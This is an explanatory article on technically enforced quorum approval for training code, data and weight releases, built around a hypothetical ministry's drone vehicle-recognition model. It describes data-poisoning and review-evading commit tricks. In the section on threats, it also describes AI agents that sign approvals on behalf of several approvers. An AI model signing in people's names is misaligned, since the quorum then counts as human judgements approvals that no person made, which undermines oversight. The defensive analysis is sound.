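# Technically enforced quorum approval for training jobs, datasets and weight releases

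## Dual control and the stages of a training pipeline

Dual control is a rule that no one can carry out a given action alone. Banks apply it to vaults, armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, and software companies apply it to changes in the programs that run their services. Many organisations that train AI models also have some version of it. For example, a second engineer reads the training code, or a committee agrees before a new model goes to users. A quorum is the more general form, in which an action needs approval from at least *k* of *n* named approvers. Engineers write this as "k-of-n".

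The rule matters for machine learning because a trained model is hard to inspect. Nobody can reliably tell from its weights, the large file of numbers that make up the model, what it will do in every situation. Its behaviour comes from the code, data and settings used in training, so anyone who can alter those can alter the behaviour. In an armed force, that may mean changing which vehicles a drone reports as hostile. Theft of weights is a separate problem with partly different remedies, and RAND (2024) studied it while leaving the integrity of models out of scope. The setting is military, but most of the working systems for enforcing approvals come from civilian software companies and AI laboratories.

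### Rules that a machine enforces

An organisation can write dual control into a handbook or build it into its systems. If the rule exists only in a handbook, an engineer can start a job without a colleague's required approval, and others will find out only afterwards, from the logs. If the rule is built into the systems, a component called the enforcement point blocks any action that lacks valid approvals, so the job does not start.

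Three conditions have to hold before an approval becomes impossible to skip.

Every route to an action that requires approval must pass through an enforcement point. If the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to a cluster of computers, checks for approvals, but an engineer can also log in to one of those computers and start training by hand, the engineer can bypass the check. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google book on building secure systems, makes this point about ordinary software, where controls on writing and building a program achieve little if an attacker can deploy a different program directly.

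The approval must also cover one exact thing, because if approvers agree only to "the September retraining", somebody can change what that name refers to after they approve it. Spradlin and colleagues advise checking what someone is deploying as well as who is deploying it, since an authorised person can make a mistake or act in bad faith.

Finally, no single person should be able to change the enforcement point. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers, or even briefly switch off the check, can bypass the quorum alone. Spradlin and colleagues call this lockdown the most challenging step in securing an automated pipeline. Their examples of holes to look for are mundane: an administrator edits the pipeline's configuration directly, or runs commands on the machine over a remote login.

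Full coverage and protection against tampering are old ideas in computer security, where engineers call a checking component with both properties a "reference monitor". Tying the approval to exact content takes more work in machine learning than in most fields because a single training job draws on many separate files.

### An invented ministry and its five approvers

A hypothetical defence ministry flies reconnaissance drones. It buys a general image-recognition model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the ministry's own archive of 400,000 labelled images until the model can tell a tank from a truck and an artillery piece from a farm trailer. The ministry retrains the model every few weeks, as new vehicles and kinds of camouflage appear.

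It names five approvers: the head of the model team, the officer who runs the image archive, a test engineer, a security officer and a representative of the drone units. Any three of them must sign before a training job starts, before the job can read the images, and before new weights go to the drones. Whoever submits a job cannot be one of the three who sign for it.

A three-of-five rule allows ten different quorums. An attacker needs three approvers, or their keys, to force a bad job through. A good job is blocked if three of the five refuse or are unreachable. In general, forcing a job through takes *k* people and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1, so a higher *k* makes forgery harder and obstruction easier. If the ministry had required all five signatures, one absent approver would have stopped every job. Its rule about submitters also makes jobs easier to block, because when one of the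 five submits a job, only four can sign it, and two absences are enough to hold it up.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a person who approves a file's hash has in effect approved only that file.

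A digital signature is data that proves the holder of a private key approved one exact hash. Each approver keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. The approver's device combines the private key with the hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone later edits the file, its hash changes and the old signature fails the check.

The ministry's approvers sign an approval manifest, a short file that lists the hashes of the code, data, settings and starting weights of one job, so they don't have to sign each of the 400,000 images. The enforcement point then automatically recomputes the hash of each input and compares it with the manifest, checks every signature against the five public keys on its list, counts the different signers, and lets the job start if there are three. It also needs a way to detect a manifest it has already accepted,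 such as a serial number or an expiry date, so that an old approval can't be used to start the same job again.

A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but not that the key's owner used it, read the manifest or understood it. A hash gives no information about a dataset's quality, so even a dataset full of false labels has a valid hash.

Machines can also sign statements about what they did or what they are running, called attestations. For example, a system can attest that a certain job took inputs with particular hashes and produced weights with a particular hash. The value of an attestation depends on how well the ministry guards the system and its signing key.

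### From code to deployment

Spradlin and colleagues define a build as any transformation of input files into output files, a test as a build whose output is usually a pass or a fail, and a deployment as any assignment of a file to an environment. A training pipeline fits these definitions fairly well: training is a build, evaluation is a test, and loading weights onto a drone is a deployment. Much civilian practice therefore carries over. One difference is that reviewers can read source code to form a view of what a program will do, but they can't do this with trained weights.

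The pipeline starts with the ministry's training code, which loads the images, feeds them to the model, measures its errors and adjusts the weights. The code is short enough for a second person to read, but a single added line could drop every picture of one vehicle type before it reaches the model.

Settings sit in a separate file, and people tend to treat them as less serious than code. The settings control how fast the weights change and how many times the job goes through the data. They usually also name the dataset and the starting weights, so editing one line can point an approved program at unapproved images. Spradlin and colleagues want settings to go through the same review as code. They observe that engineers who would never build from a privately altered copy of the code may change settings without asking anyone.

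Data is the largest input and the hardest to review, because no approver will look at 400,000 pictures. Someone could poison the dataset by relabeling one kind of launcher as a truck in a few hundred of them, and the approvers would see only a hash and perhaps a summary of what changed since the last version.

The training job combines code, settings, data and starting weights and runs on the cluster. A gate fits naturally just before the job starts, because everything the approvers need to identify already exists and no computing time has been wasted. The admission controller is the part of a cluster scheduler that accepts or rejects a job before it runs.

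While the job runs, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, so that engineers don't lose a week's work in a crash. Each checkpoint is also a usable model, which someone could copy out early or replace with other weights before the job resumes.

The ministry then evaluates the finished model by running it on pictures held back from training and comparing the scores with a pass mark. Anyone who controls these pictures or the pass mark can get a bad model approved without changing the model, so the evaluation needs its own protection. The result must also include the hash of the weights that were tested.

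At release, the approvers decide that one set of weights is the official version. Deployment puts that version on the drones. The steps are separate because a release can sit in storage for months, and an old release that was properly signed may since have turned out to be faulty.

A gate at one stage does not protect the others. If the ministry guards only the training job, someone can replace the weights file afterwards. If it guards only the release, five people are signing a file that none of them can read, with no assurance about how it was made. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) notes that the life cycle of an AI system is not necessarily linear, and that new training data or new models may change a system while it is in use. The approvers will therefore face the same decisions every few weeks, and a gate that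 takes two days to pass will delay the work by two days each time.

### Four threats

Dual control most obviously addresses the malicious insider, someone with legitimate access who wants the model to fail, or to fail in a chosen way. According to Spradlin and colleagues, a second reviewer makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected, because the attacker has to craft a change that will survive review, but review gives no protection against people who collude.

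The enforcement point cannot distinguish an outsider using a stolen account from the insider who owns it, so a quorum helps only while the thief holds fewer than *k* keys. That depends on how separately the approvers keep their keys. If one help-desk employee can reset the credentials of all five approvers, that employee alone can meet the ministry's three-of-five requirement.

A newer case is the AI agent that uses an employee's credentials and permissions to edit code, submit jobs and read results on their behalf. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a US Army task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026), an Army official worried that vulnerable agents would give adversaries another target. Agents can also undermine a quorum.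 If three approvers each let the same assistant read manifests and sign for them, the enforcement point counts three signatures although only one judgement was made, possibly not by a human. Requiring a physical act for each signature, such as touching a hardware key, stops the agent from signing alone but does not ensure that the approver reads the manifest.

Honest mistakes are probably the most common of the four. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of an engineer who builds from a local copy with unreviewed changes. At the ministry, someone might train on last year's labels because two folders have similar names. A hash check catches the error if the manifest lists the right folder's hash and the job reads the wrong folder. If the manifest lists the wrong folder's hash, the check passes and an approver has to notice the mistake.

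### What US standards and law require

The clearest official basis for dual control in computing is SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-3(2) requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization, meaning approval by two authorised individuals, for privileged commands or other actions it chooses. CM-5(4) applies the same requirement to changes in chosen system components, and both people should have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. Neither control mentions AI. A companion control, CM-3(1), calls for automated mechanisms that prohibit changes until the designated approvals arrive.

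Taken together, these come close to an enforced quorum of two. The large gap is that NIST lets each organisation choose which actions need dual authorization. The catalogue suggests it for deleting backups and wiping storage media, and an organisation could stop there and leave its training cluster open to anyone with a login. CM-5(4) also relies on people to confirm that a change matches the approved one, which software can check automatically by comparing hashes. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response.

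The Department of Defense's guide applies this family of controls to AI, using the US government's version for national security systems. It is guidance, and stakeholders choose the measures that are appropriate and feasible for their system.

Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to establish a department-wide AI security policy covering threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, with requirements that will bind contractors. The framework's scope closely matches the training pipeline, covering source code, weights, the data used in development and evaluation software. The risks it lists include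 insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering. Neither section mentions dual control. Section 1513 also requires the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which opponents of a three-signature rule could cite.

It is unclear how soon any of this will affect contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification for defence contractors. On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, suspended the second phase of that scheme and began reviewing the whole scheme, but kept the first phase's self-assessments (Department of War, 2026).

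The Department of War's newest software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), has been in force since 8 September 2026. It requires the department's components to have a human review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, but that provision does not require a second reviewer. The instruction also requires signed evidence of how software was produced, but it exempts software built with research and prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. An American counterpart of the ministry's vehicle model could go through its first rounds of training under that exemption.

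## How cryptography enforces a quorum

The ministry can enforce its three-of-five rule with a server that counts signatures, or it can split the signing key among the approvers so that two of them working together cannot produce a valid signature. Splitting the key is stronger against some attackers, but it makes it harder to find out afterwards who approved a bad job, which an armed force will probably care about.

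### A server that counts signatures

In the simplest arrangement, each approver signs the manifest separately and the enforcement point counts the valid signatures. The approvers can sign hours apart, from different places, using any ordinary signature method.

The signed manifest also records whose keys approved the job. If a bad job gets through, an investigator can see that it was signed with the keys of the archive officer, the test engineer and the security officer, although someone else may have used them. Replacing an approver takes a minute, since an administrator just removes one public key from the list and adds another. Changing the list must also require a quorum, or one administrator could add three keys of their own.

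The ministry has to trust the server completely, because an attacker who controls it can start a job without any signatures.

### Splitting a key with Shamir's secret sharing

Alternatively, the five approvers could share one private key, and the enforcement point would hold one public key. Cutting the private key into five pieces would work poorly, because each piece would reveal part of the key and the ministry would need all five to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1.

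Suppose the key is the number 11. (Real keys can run to 76 digits, but the steps are the same.) For a three-of-five rule, a dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 5, and writes down

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The key is the value of the curve at x = 0. Each approver gets the value at one other point:

- f(1) = 19, which leaves 2
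- f(2) = 37, which leaves 3
- f(3) = 65, which leaves 14
- f(4) = 103, which leaves 1
- f(5) = 151, which leaves 15

The dealer then destroys the key and the two random numbers.

To recover the key, three approvers multiply each share by a weight and add up the results. The weights depend only on which approvers are present. For approver *i*, the weight is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other approvers *j* in the group. If approvers 1, 2 and 3 turn up, their weights are 3, −3 and 1, and

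3·2 − 3·3 + 1·14 = 11

Approvers 3, 4 and 5 have the weights 10, −15 and 6. The weighted sum of their shares is 10·14 − 15·1 + 6·15 = 215, which also leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17.

Suppose only approvers 1 and 2 collude. Their shares are 2 and 3, so they can work out that the key equals the third share minus 3. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different key. If it were 15, for example, the key would be 12, and the curve 12 + 10x + 14x² passes through both of their points. Exactly one such curve exists for each of the 17 possible keys. Because the dealer chose the other two numbers at random, all 17 keys are equally likely, so the colluders know no more about the key than someone with no shares, and a faster computer would not help them.

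To sign something, the approvers have to bring three shares to one machine, which rebuilds the key and signs with it. Malicious software on that machine can keep a copy of the key and sign without the approvers from then on. The dealer also held the whole key at the start. Shamir's scheme therefore protects a key well in storage but poorly in use, so it suits a backup key that comes out of a safe every few years better than one the ministry needs every few weeks. The signature also doesn't show which three approvers took part.

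### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature lets approvers sign together without any one machine having to hold the whole key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies one such scheme. In FROST, the approvers hold Shamir shares as before, but each uses their share on their own device and sends out only the result of a calculation. A program called the coordinator passes messages between them.

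Signing takes two rounds. In the first, each approver's device picks fresh random numbers, called nonces, and sends the coordinator commitments to them, which are public values that fix the nonces without revealing them. In the second, the coordinator sends each device the manifest and everyone's commitments. Each device hashes these together with the group's public key to get a number *c*, called the challenge, and returns

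zᵢ = rᵢ + c·wᵢ·sᵢ

where sᵢ is the approver's share, wᵢ is the weight from Shamir's scheme and rᵢ comes from the nonces. (FROST builds rᵢ out of two nonces, to block a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.) The coordinator adds up the three results.

The earlier example shows why this works. Suppose approvers 1, 2 and 3 have the values 4, 7 and 10 for rᵢ, and the challenge is 5. Their weighted shares are 6, −9 and 14. Approver 1 returns 4 + 5·6 = 34, which leaves 0 after division by 17. Approver 2 returns 7 − 5·9 = −38, which leaves 13, and approver 3 returns 10 + 5·14 = 80, which leaves 12. These remainders add up to 25, which leaves 8. A single person holding the whole key, 11, and the combined random number, 21, would have computed 21 + 5·11 = 76, which also leaves 8. The approvers therefore produce the same signature without any device computing the whole key.

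Anyone can check the resulting signature with the group's public key, as if one person had signed. Connolly and colleagues include a version that produces signatures compatible with existing software for Ed25519, a widely used signature method. If the ministry's drones already check an Ed25519 signature before loading weights, the ministry could require a quorum to produce that signature without changing the drones.

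The coordinator holds no secrets. According to Connolly and colleagues, an attacker who controls it and up to *k* − 1 of the approvers still cannot forge a signature, provided someone generated and distributed the shares securely. The devices need good random numbers and must never use a nonce twice. In the toy example, if approver 1 reused the value 4 with a challenge of 6, the device would return 40, which leaves a remainder of 6. An attacker could subtract the earlier answer, 0, to get the approver's weighted share, then divide by the weight, 3, to get the share itself.

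Any one of the three approvers the coordinator picks can make a FROST signing attempt fail by refusing to answer or by sending a wrong result. The coordinator can trace a wrong result to its sender and try again with somebody else, but FROST has no built-in way to identify an approver who stays silent, so the surrounding software has to do that.

The ministry also loses its record of who signed. It could keep the coordinator's logs, but these are not conclusive, because three approvers who pool their shares can reconstruct the whole curve and calculate the other two shares. In the example, the holders of 2, 3 and 14 can work out that approver 4 holds 1 and approver 5 holds 15, and can then sign in those approvers' names. With separate keys, three colluders can sign only as themselves.

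A threshold signature also does not remove the need for an enforcement point. It shows that three shares went into the approval, but a scheduler still has to check it before starting the job, and an administrator who turns off that check needs no approvers. Encrypting the weights so that only a quorum can decrypt them does not rely on such a check, because nobody can load the weights without the key. For approving training jobs, the ministry would do better to count separate signatures, which are simpler and leave a clear record. FROST makes more sense where the checking device has room for only one public key, or where the ministry cannot easily update the device.

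### Creating and replacing shares

Someone has to create the shares first. Connolly and colleagues leave this step outside the signing protocol but describe one option, which is to use a trusted dealer. The ministry would have to trust the dealer to use good randomness, keep the key confidential and delete it after handing out the shares. A dealer who secretly keeps a copy can sign alone for as long as the key is in use.

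Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each approver secretly picks a random number, encodes it in a curve, and sends every colleague one point on that curve. Each then adds up the points they hold to get their share. If the five approvers pick 4, 9, 2, 10 and 3, the key is their sum, 28, which is 11 modulo 17. Nobody knows the key because nobody has seen anyone else's number. An approver could cheat by sending points that don't lie on one curve, so practical protocols also make each approver publish commitments that the others use to check their points.

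These protocols are easy to get wrong. A paper summarised in a notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024) showed that one of the few published protocols for sharing election keys with a threshold was insecure. Belenios, a voting system that claimed to rely on that protocol, did not have the same flaw.

Approvers can also refresh their shares without changing the key. They jointly generate a random curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as 4x + 2x², and each adds the curve's value at their own x to their old share. Modulo 17, the shares 2, 3 and 14 become 8, 2 and 10, and the key is still 11, because 3·8 − 3·2 + 10 = 28. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so a thief who steals one share before a refresh and two after it cannot recover the key.

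A similar exchange, called resharing, moves the key to a different group of people. At least three current approvers each split their own share among the new members, who combine the pieces into fresh shares. The public key stays the same, so the drones need no update. However, any three of the old shares still work together, and the ministry cannot prove that anyone deleted theirs. If it has reason to distrust a departing approver, it should generate a new key and replace the public key everywhere. If approvers used separate signatures instead, the ministry would only have to remove that person from the server's list.

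### Hardware security modules and the DNSSEC ceremony

Many organisations that need a quorum for an important key use a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without letting anyone copy them out. HSMs that enforce a quorum work only after *k* of *n* smart cards have activated them. The whole key sits inside the device, so the owner has to trust the device and its manufacturer to keep the key secret, but not the computer the device is plugged into.

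The best-known example protects the root key-signing key of the internet's Domain Name System, which translates names into numerical addresses. An addition called DNSSEC signs the system's answers so that computers can detect forged ones, and these signatures form a chain that leads back to the root key. IANA manages this key, and its *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate any HSM that holds it. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with Verisign, which maintains the root zone, or with ICANN and PTI, which run IANA. Under the policy, staff may generate keys only at ceremonies planned in advance, and the private key may leave an HSM only for distribution and backup.

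CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the ceremony. The officers' smart cards come out of individual deposit boxes inside a safe. Staff start a laptop from a read-only DVD, connect it to the HSM, and log the HSM's output. The officers' cards activate the HSM. Someone then plugs in a USB drive with a file listing the keys that need signatures. A program checks the file and shows the details on screen, including the dates between which each signature will be valid.

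The cards switch the HSM on but do not approve a particular document, so people then have to watch what the laptop sends to it. The HSM also cannot detect whether three people brought the cards or one person collected them. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), from another organisation that runs DNSSEC, instructs the administrator to put the HSM online with operator cards 1, 2 and 5 and the PIN 11223344. The PIN evidently added little protection, since it appeared in the script, so the ceremony relied on witnesses and sealed bags to guard against one person collecting the cards.

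A ceremony like this is too slow for the ministry's ordinary work of several approvals every few weeks. It would suit the key that signs the list of approvers, because that list rarely changes.

### The odds of forgery and delay

How much protection does a quorum add? If each of *n* approvers has the same probability *p* of something happening to them, independently of the others, the probability that it happens to at least *k* of them is

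P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*.

The formula works for both security and availability. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising any given approver over some period. Under the three-of-five rule, the chance of compromising enough of them is

10·0.02³·0.98² + 5·0.02⁴·0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000. If each approver is available 90% of the time, putting 0.9 into the same formula gives a 0.991 chance that at least three can sign. The table compares other rules on the same assumptions. The 2% and 90% are invented, so the comparison matters more than the exact values.

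| Rule | Chance that an attacker gets a quorum | Chance that a quorum is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.0004 | 0.81 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0012 | 0.972 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.000008 | 0.729 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00008 | 0.991 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.000000003 | 0.590 |
| 3-of-7 | 0.0003 | 0.9998 |

The two-person rule is about five times easier to defeat than three-of-five, and almost one job in five has to wait because someone is away. Adding spare approvers is an easy way to avoid delays, but each one gives the attacker another target. The ministry's ban on submitters approving their own jobs also causes delays. When one of the five submits a job, availability falls from 0.991 to 0.948, so about one such job in twenty would have to wait, compared with fewer than one in a hundred otherwise.

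### When approvers fail together

All of these figures depend on the assumption that compromising one approver makes it no easier to compromise the next, which is false in most organisations. The ministry's five approvers probably carry the same model of laptop, and one management system can install software on all five laptops. They use the same signing program, so one bug affects everybody. They also have the same employer, which matters more in an armed force than in most workplaces because a senior officer may be able to order three approvers to sign.

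Even a small risk shared by all the approvers can outweigh the risk of separate compromises. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single event, such as a malicious update to the signing program, compromises all five approvers at once. The chance of a forged approval rises about 14-fold, from 0.00008 to about 0.0011, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. Raising the threshold from three to four, or even to five, would barely change the total. The ministry would gain more by putting two of the approvers on different hardware and software.

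Shared failures also affect availability. If all five approvers depend on a network that is down 1% of the time, the chance of reaching a quorum falls from 0.991 to about 0.98. Spare approvers on the same network would raise it slightly, but never above 0.99.

IANA's rule about separate organisations directly addresses the problem of approvers sharing an employer. A ministry can't easily show outsiders a classified model's manifest, but it could draw its approvers from different services or include an inspector who reports to someone outside the drone programme's chain of command.

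### The IACR election that nobody could decrypt

Losing a key can do as much damage as having it stolen. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many inventors of these schemes, learned this in its 2025 election. It used Helios, an online voting system that publishes encrypted ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result so that no two could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

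One trustee irretrievably lost their part of the key, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had already supplied their parts, but the result was unreadable without the third. IACR declared the election void and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. One trustee resigned and was replaced for the new vote. IACR also said it would move to a two-of-three threshold and give trustees a written procedure for handling their keys.

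The original three-of-three rule was partly due to a software limitation. In the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), the hosts pointed out that Helios did not support decryption by only some of the trustees, although cryptographers have known how to do this for decades. Bernhard, who works on voting systems, thought other developers had added this feature to their own versions of Helios.

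Under the table's assumptions, moving from three-of-three to two-of-three raises availability from 0.729 to 0.972. It also makes a successful attack about 150 times more likely and lets two trustees collude successfully, which the old rule prevented. IACR's choice still seems right for an election with three trustees, since the association had just suffered the failure that the new rule addresses. An organisation that wanted to keep the protection against two colluders could have used three-of-five instead.

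The consequences of losing a key depend on what it is used for. If three approvers lose their signing keys, work stops until the ministry issues new ones and updates the systems that check them. If they lose their shares of a decryption key, any data that needs that key may become permanently unreadable. Backups reduce that risk, but each one could also be stolen.

### Where the standards stand

RFC 9591, which describes FROST, is an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, a research body, and is explicitly not a standard. A defence ministry that wants government-approved threshold cryptography will have to wait. NIST published its first report on threshold cryptography in 2019, and its notes on threshold versions of Schnorr signatures, the family that includes FROST, have been a draft since August 2022.

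The current effort began in January 2026, when *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs. An earlier clarification, *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (Brandao, 2025), explains that teams must prove their scheme remains secure against participants who actively break the rules, and give technical arguments that it remains secure against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running.

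Every team must submit a preview before a full package. By October 2026 NIST had collected 60 previews in three rounds, including one for FROST. The full packages will need a technical specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. In November NIST had still not confirmed the package deadlines, so approved standards are probably years away.

Quantum computers make the wait a bigger problem. FROST relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which a large enough quantum computer could do, and Connolly and colleagues state that the scheme is not designed to resist one. This matters for military equipment, which can stay in service for decades. Three of the previews are for threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature method that NIST has standardised to withstand quantum computers, but the teams behind two of them say that patents or pending patents may apply.

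Newer mathematics may also have undiscovered weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affects no system in use, but one of the 60 previews is for a threshold version of HAWK. Dividing a key among five people does not help if an attacker can forge the signature without the key. A server that counts separate signatures has an advantage because the ministry can give its approvers ordinary ML-DSA keys now and replace them if somebody finds a weakness.

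## Two-person review of training code

The ministry's approvers sign a hash of the training code, but their signatures mean little unless somebody competent has read the code. Many software companies make a second engineer read each change before it takes effect. They keep the code in a repository, which stores every version of each file. An engineer submits a proposed change as what GitHub and similar services call a pull request. After a colleague reads and approves it, the repository merges the change into the main branch, the version everyone works from.

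### SLSA's tracks and levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades how well an organisation protects this process. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has a Source track, which covers how code gets into a repository, and a Build track, which covers how machines turn that code into a program. An organisation earns a level on each track separately.

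Source Level 1 requires only a version control system such as Git, which gives each saved version, or commit, its own hash. At Level 2 the system must also keep a permanent history and issue signed records of who changed what, and when. Nobody may rewrite a branch's history or move a tag, a label such as "v1.2" that marks one commit as a release. In March 2025, an attacker used a leaked access token to move almost every tag of tj-actions/changed-files, a component used by about 23,000 repositories, to one malicious commit. Repositories that fetched the component by tag then ran the attacker's code.

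At Level 3, the system enforces the rules the organisation has set for a branch, such as requiring certain tests to pass, and keeps evidence that enforcement was continuous. If someone turns off a rule and merges a change, the period of continuous enforcement restarts.

Level 4 adds review by two people, a requirement that SLSA (2025) described as controversial. Companies often enable it early, but a project with a single maintainer struggles to meet it. It was therefore placed in the top level so that small projects could still reach the other three.

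### Level 4, clause by clause

At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires at least two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the author and one reviewer, or two reviewers. This is looser than the ministry's rule for training jobs, under which a submitter cannot be one of the signers. *Source* recommends but does not require that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code.

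The approval has to apply to the final revision, so any later edit needs a new review. Otherwise an attacker could get a colleague to approve a harmless change and then swap in a harmful one before the merge.

An approval also applies only where it was given, usually one repository and one branch. Suppose two of the ministry's engineers approve a change on an experimental branch that skips all blurred pictures for a quick test. Moving that change to the main branch requires another review, even though the code is identical.

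The system must show reviewers clearly what the change will do. For plain text, it must display the lines that differ. For images and other files, displaying something a person can interpret is recommended but not required.

Even a readable view can hide a harmful commit if it shows only the combined change. Suppose an engineer submits two commits together. The first adds a line that makes the training script skip every picture of a rocket launcher, and the second deletes that line. The reviewer finds nothing harmful in the combined change and approves it. The first commit is now part of the main branch's history, so a scheduler that accepts any commit from that history would run it. To prevent this, SLSA recommends either merging each reviewed change as a single commit or putting every commit through the full process.

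The last clause lets an organisation give a standing exception from review to a trusted robot, an automated program whose identity and code no single person can influence. SLSA's examples include programs that copy code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes updates to software libraries. This exception is hard to reconcile with the specification's own list of threats, which recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write, because an attacker may take over the robot. The ministry should grant no such exceptions for training code. Anyone relying on another organisation's Level 4 claim should ask which exceptions that organisation has granted.

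### Repository settings and gittuf

An administrator can set GitHub to require a pull request for every change to the main branch and to cancel old approvals when somebody adds a commit. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the second setting to stop an attacker from adding dangerous code just before a merge. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer option that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for chosen files. The ministry could require two approvals from the model team for the training scripts, plus one from the archive officer's team for any settings file that names a dataset.

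The same rule can exempt files from review, which is risky. In one of SLSA's examples, an organisation exempts documentation, which it defines as any file whose name ends in ".md". An attacker adds a malicious program named help.md without review and later gets someone to run it.

These settings sit in the hosting service's database, so anyone who controls the server can bypass them. In March 2021 an attacker put two malicious commits into the code of PHP, a widely used programming language, under the names of two of its developers. The project traced the breach to its own server rather than to either developer's account, and moved to GitHub. A ministry with classified code may have to run its own server, in which case it could not move to an outside host.

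A tool called gittuf addresses this by storing the rules and the evidence inside the repository, where anyone with a copy can check them. Each time a branch moves to a new commit, gittuf adds a signed log entry containing the branch name, the new commit and the hash of the previous entry. Reviewers sign their approvals separately. A policy file, which needs a quorum to change, contains rules such as "two of these three keys can advance the main branch". To verify a copy, a program goes through the log from the beginning and checks every move against the policy in force at the time.

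Someone who takes over the ministry's server could still add a commit and a log entry, but could not produce the missing signatures. The build server would reject the commit, provided it runs the check and got its trusted keys from somewhere other than the ministry's server. Merging becomes somewhat less convenient, because a merge made by clicking a button on a website does not automatically carry a signature from one of the permitted keys. The tool is also young. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* announced that it had reached beta.

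### From reviewed code to a running program

Review protects the source code in the repository, but computers run a program built from that code. The build server therefore produces provenance, a signed record of how it built the program. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that this record list the hash of the output, the source code, the libraries and tools used, the command that started the build and any other details needed to repeat the build.

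The ministry could connect the two stages with signed records. The repository issues a signed statement that a commit passed two-person review. The build server fetches that commit directly from the repository, packages the training program and its libraries into a single file called a container image, and signs provenance containing the hashes of the commit and the image. When someone submits a job, the scheduler hashes the image, finds the matching provenance, reads the commit's hash from it and looks for the review statement. If either record is missing, the job does not start. Google uses a similar check, called Binary Authorization for Borg, on its own systems.

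A small obstacle to doing this with SLSA's standard format is that the list of source levels a review statement can name stops at Level 3, apparently through an oversight. But organisations can add their own properties, so the ministry could define one that means "two humans other than the submitter approved this".

The scheduler also needs a list of expected provenance values. Accurate provenance can show that the program came from an unofficial copy of the repository or an unprotected branch, and the scheduler can catch that only by comparing the provenance with the list. Anyone who can edit the list can defeat the check, and SLSA suggests two-party control over changes to it.

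The Build level determines how far the provenance can be trusted. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists, and it is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At Level 3, the service must also stop builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is building. In a 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, an earlier run planted malicious content in a cache that a later build used, and that build exposed its signing identity (SLSA, 2026). A Level 3 service would have blocked the route through the cache. Machine-learning teams rely heavily on caches to save time, so the ministry should check whether its build server shares them between jobs.

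### SushiSwap and xz

A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a commit that redirected customers' cryptocurrency to the contractor. SLSA cites this attack as one that two-person review could have caught. The contractor acted alone, and Level 4 would have required a second person to agree to the commit.

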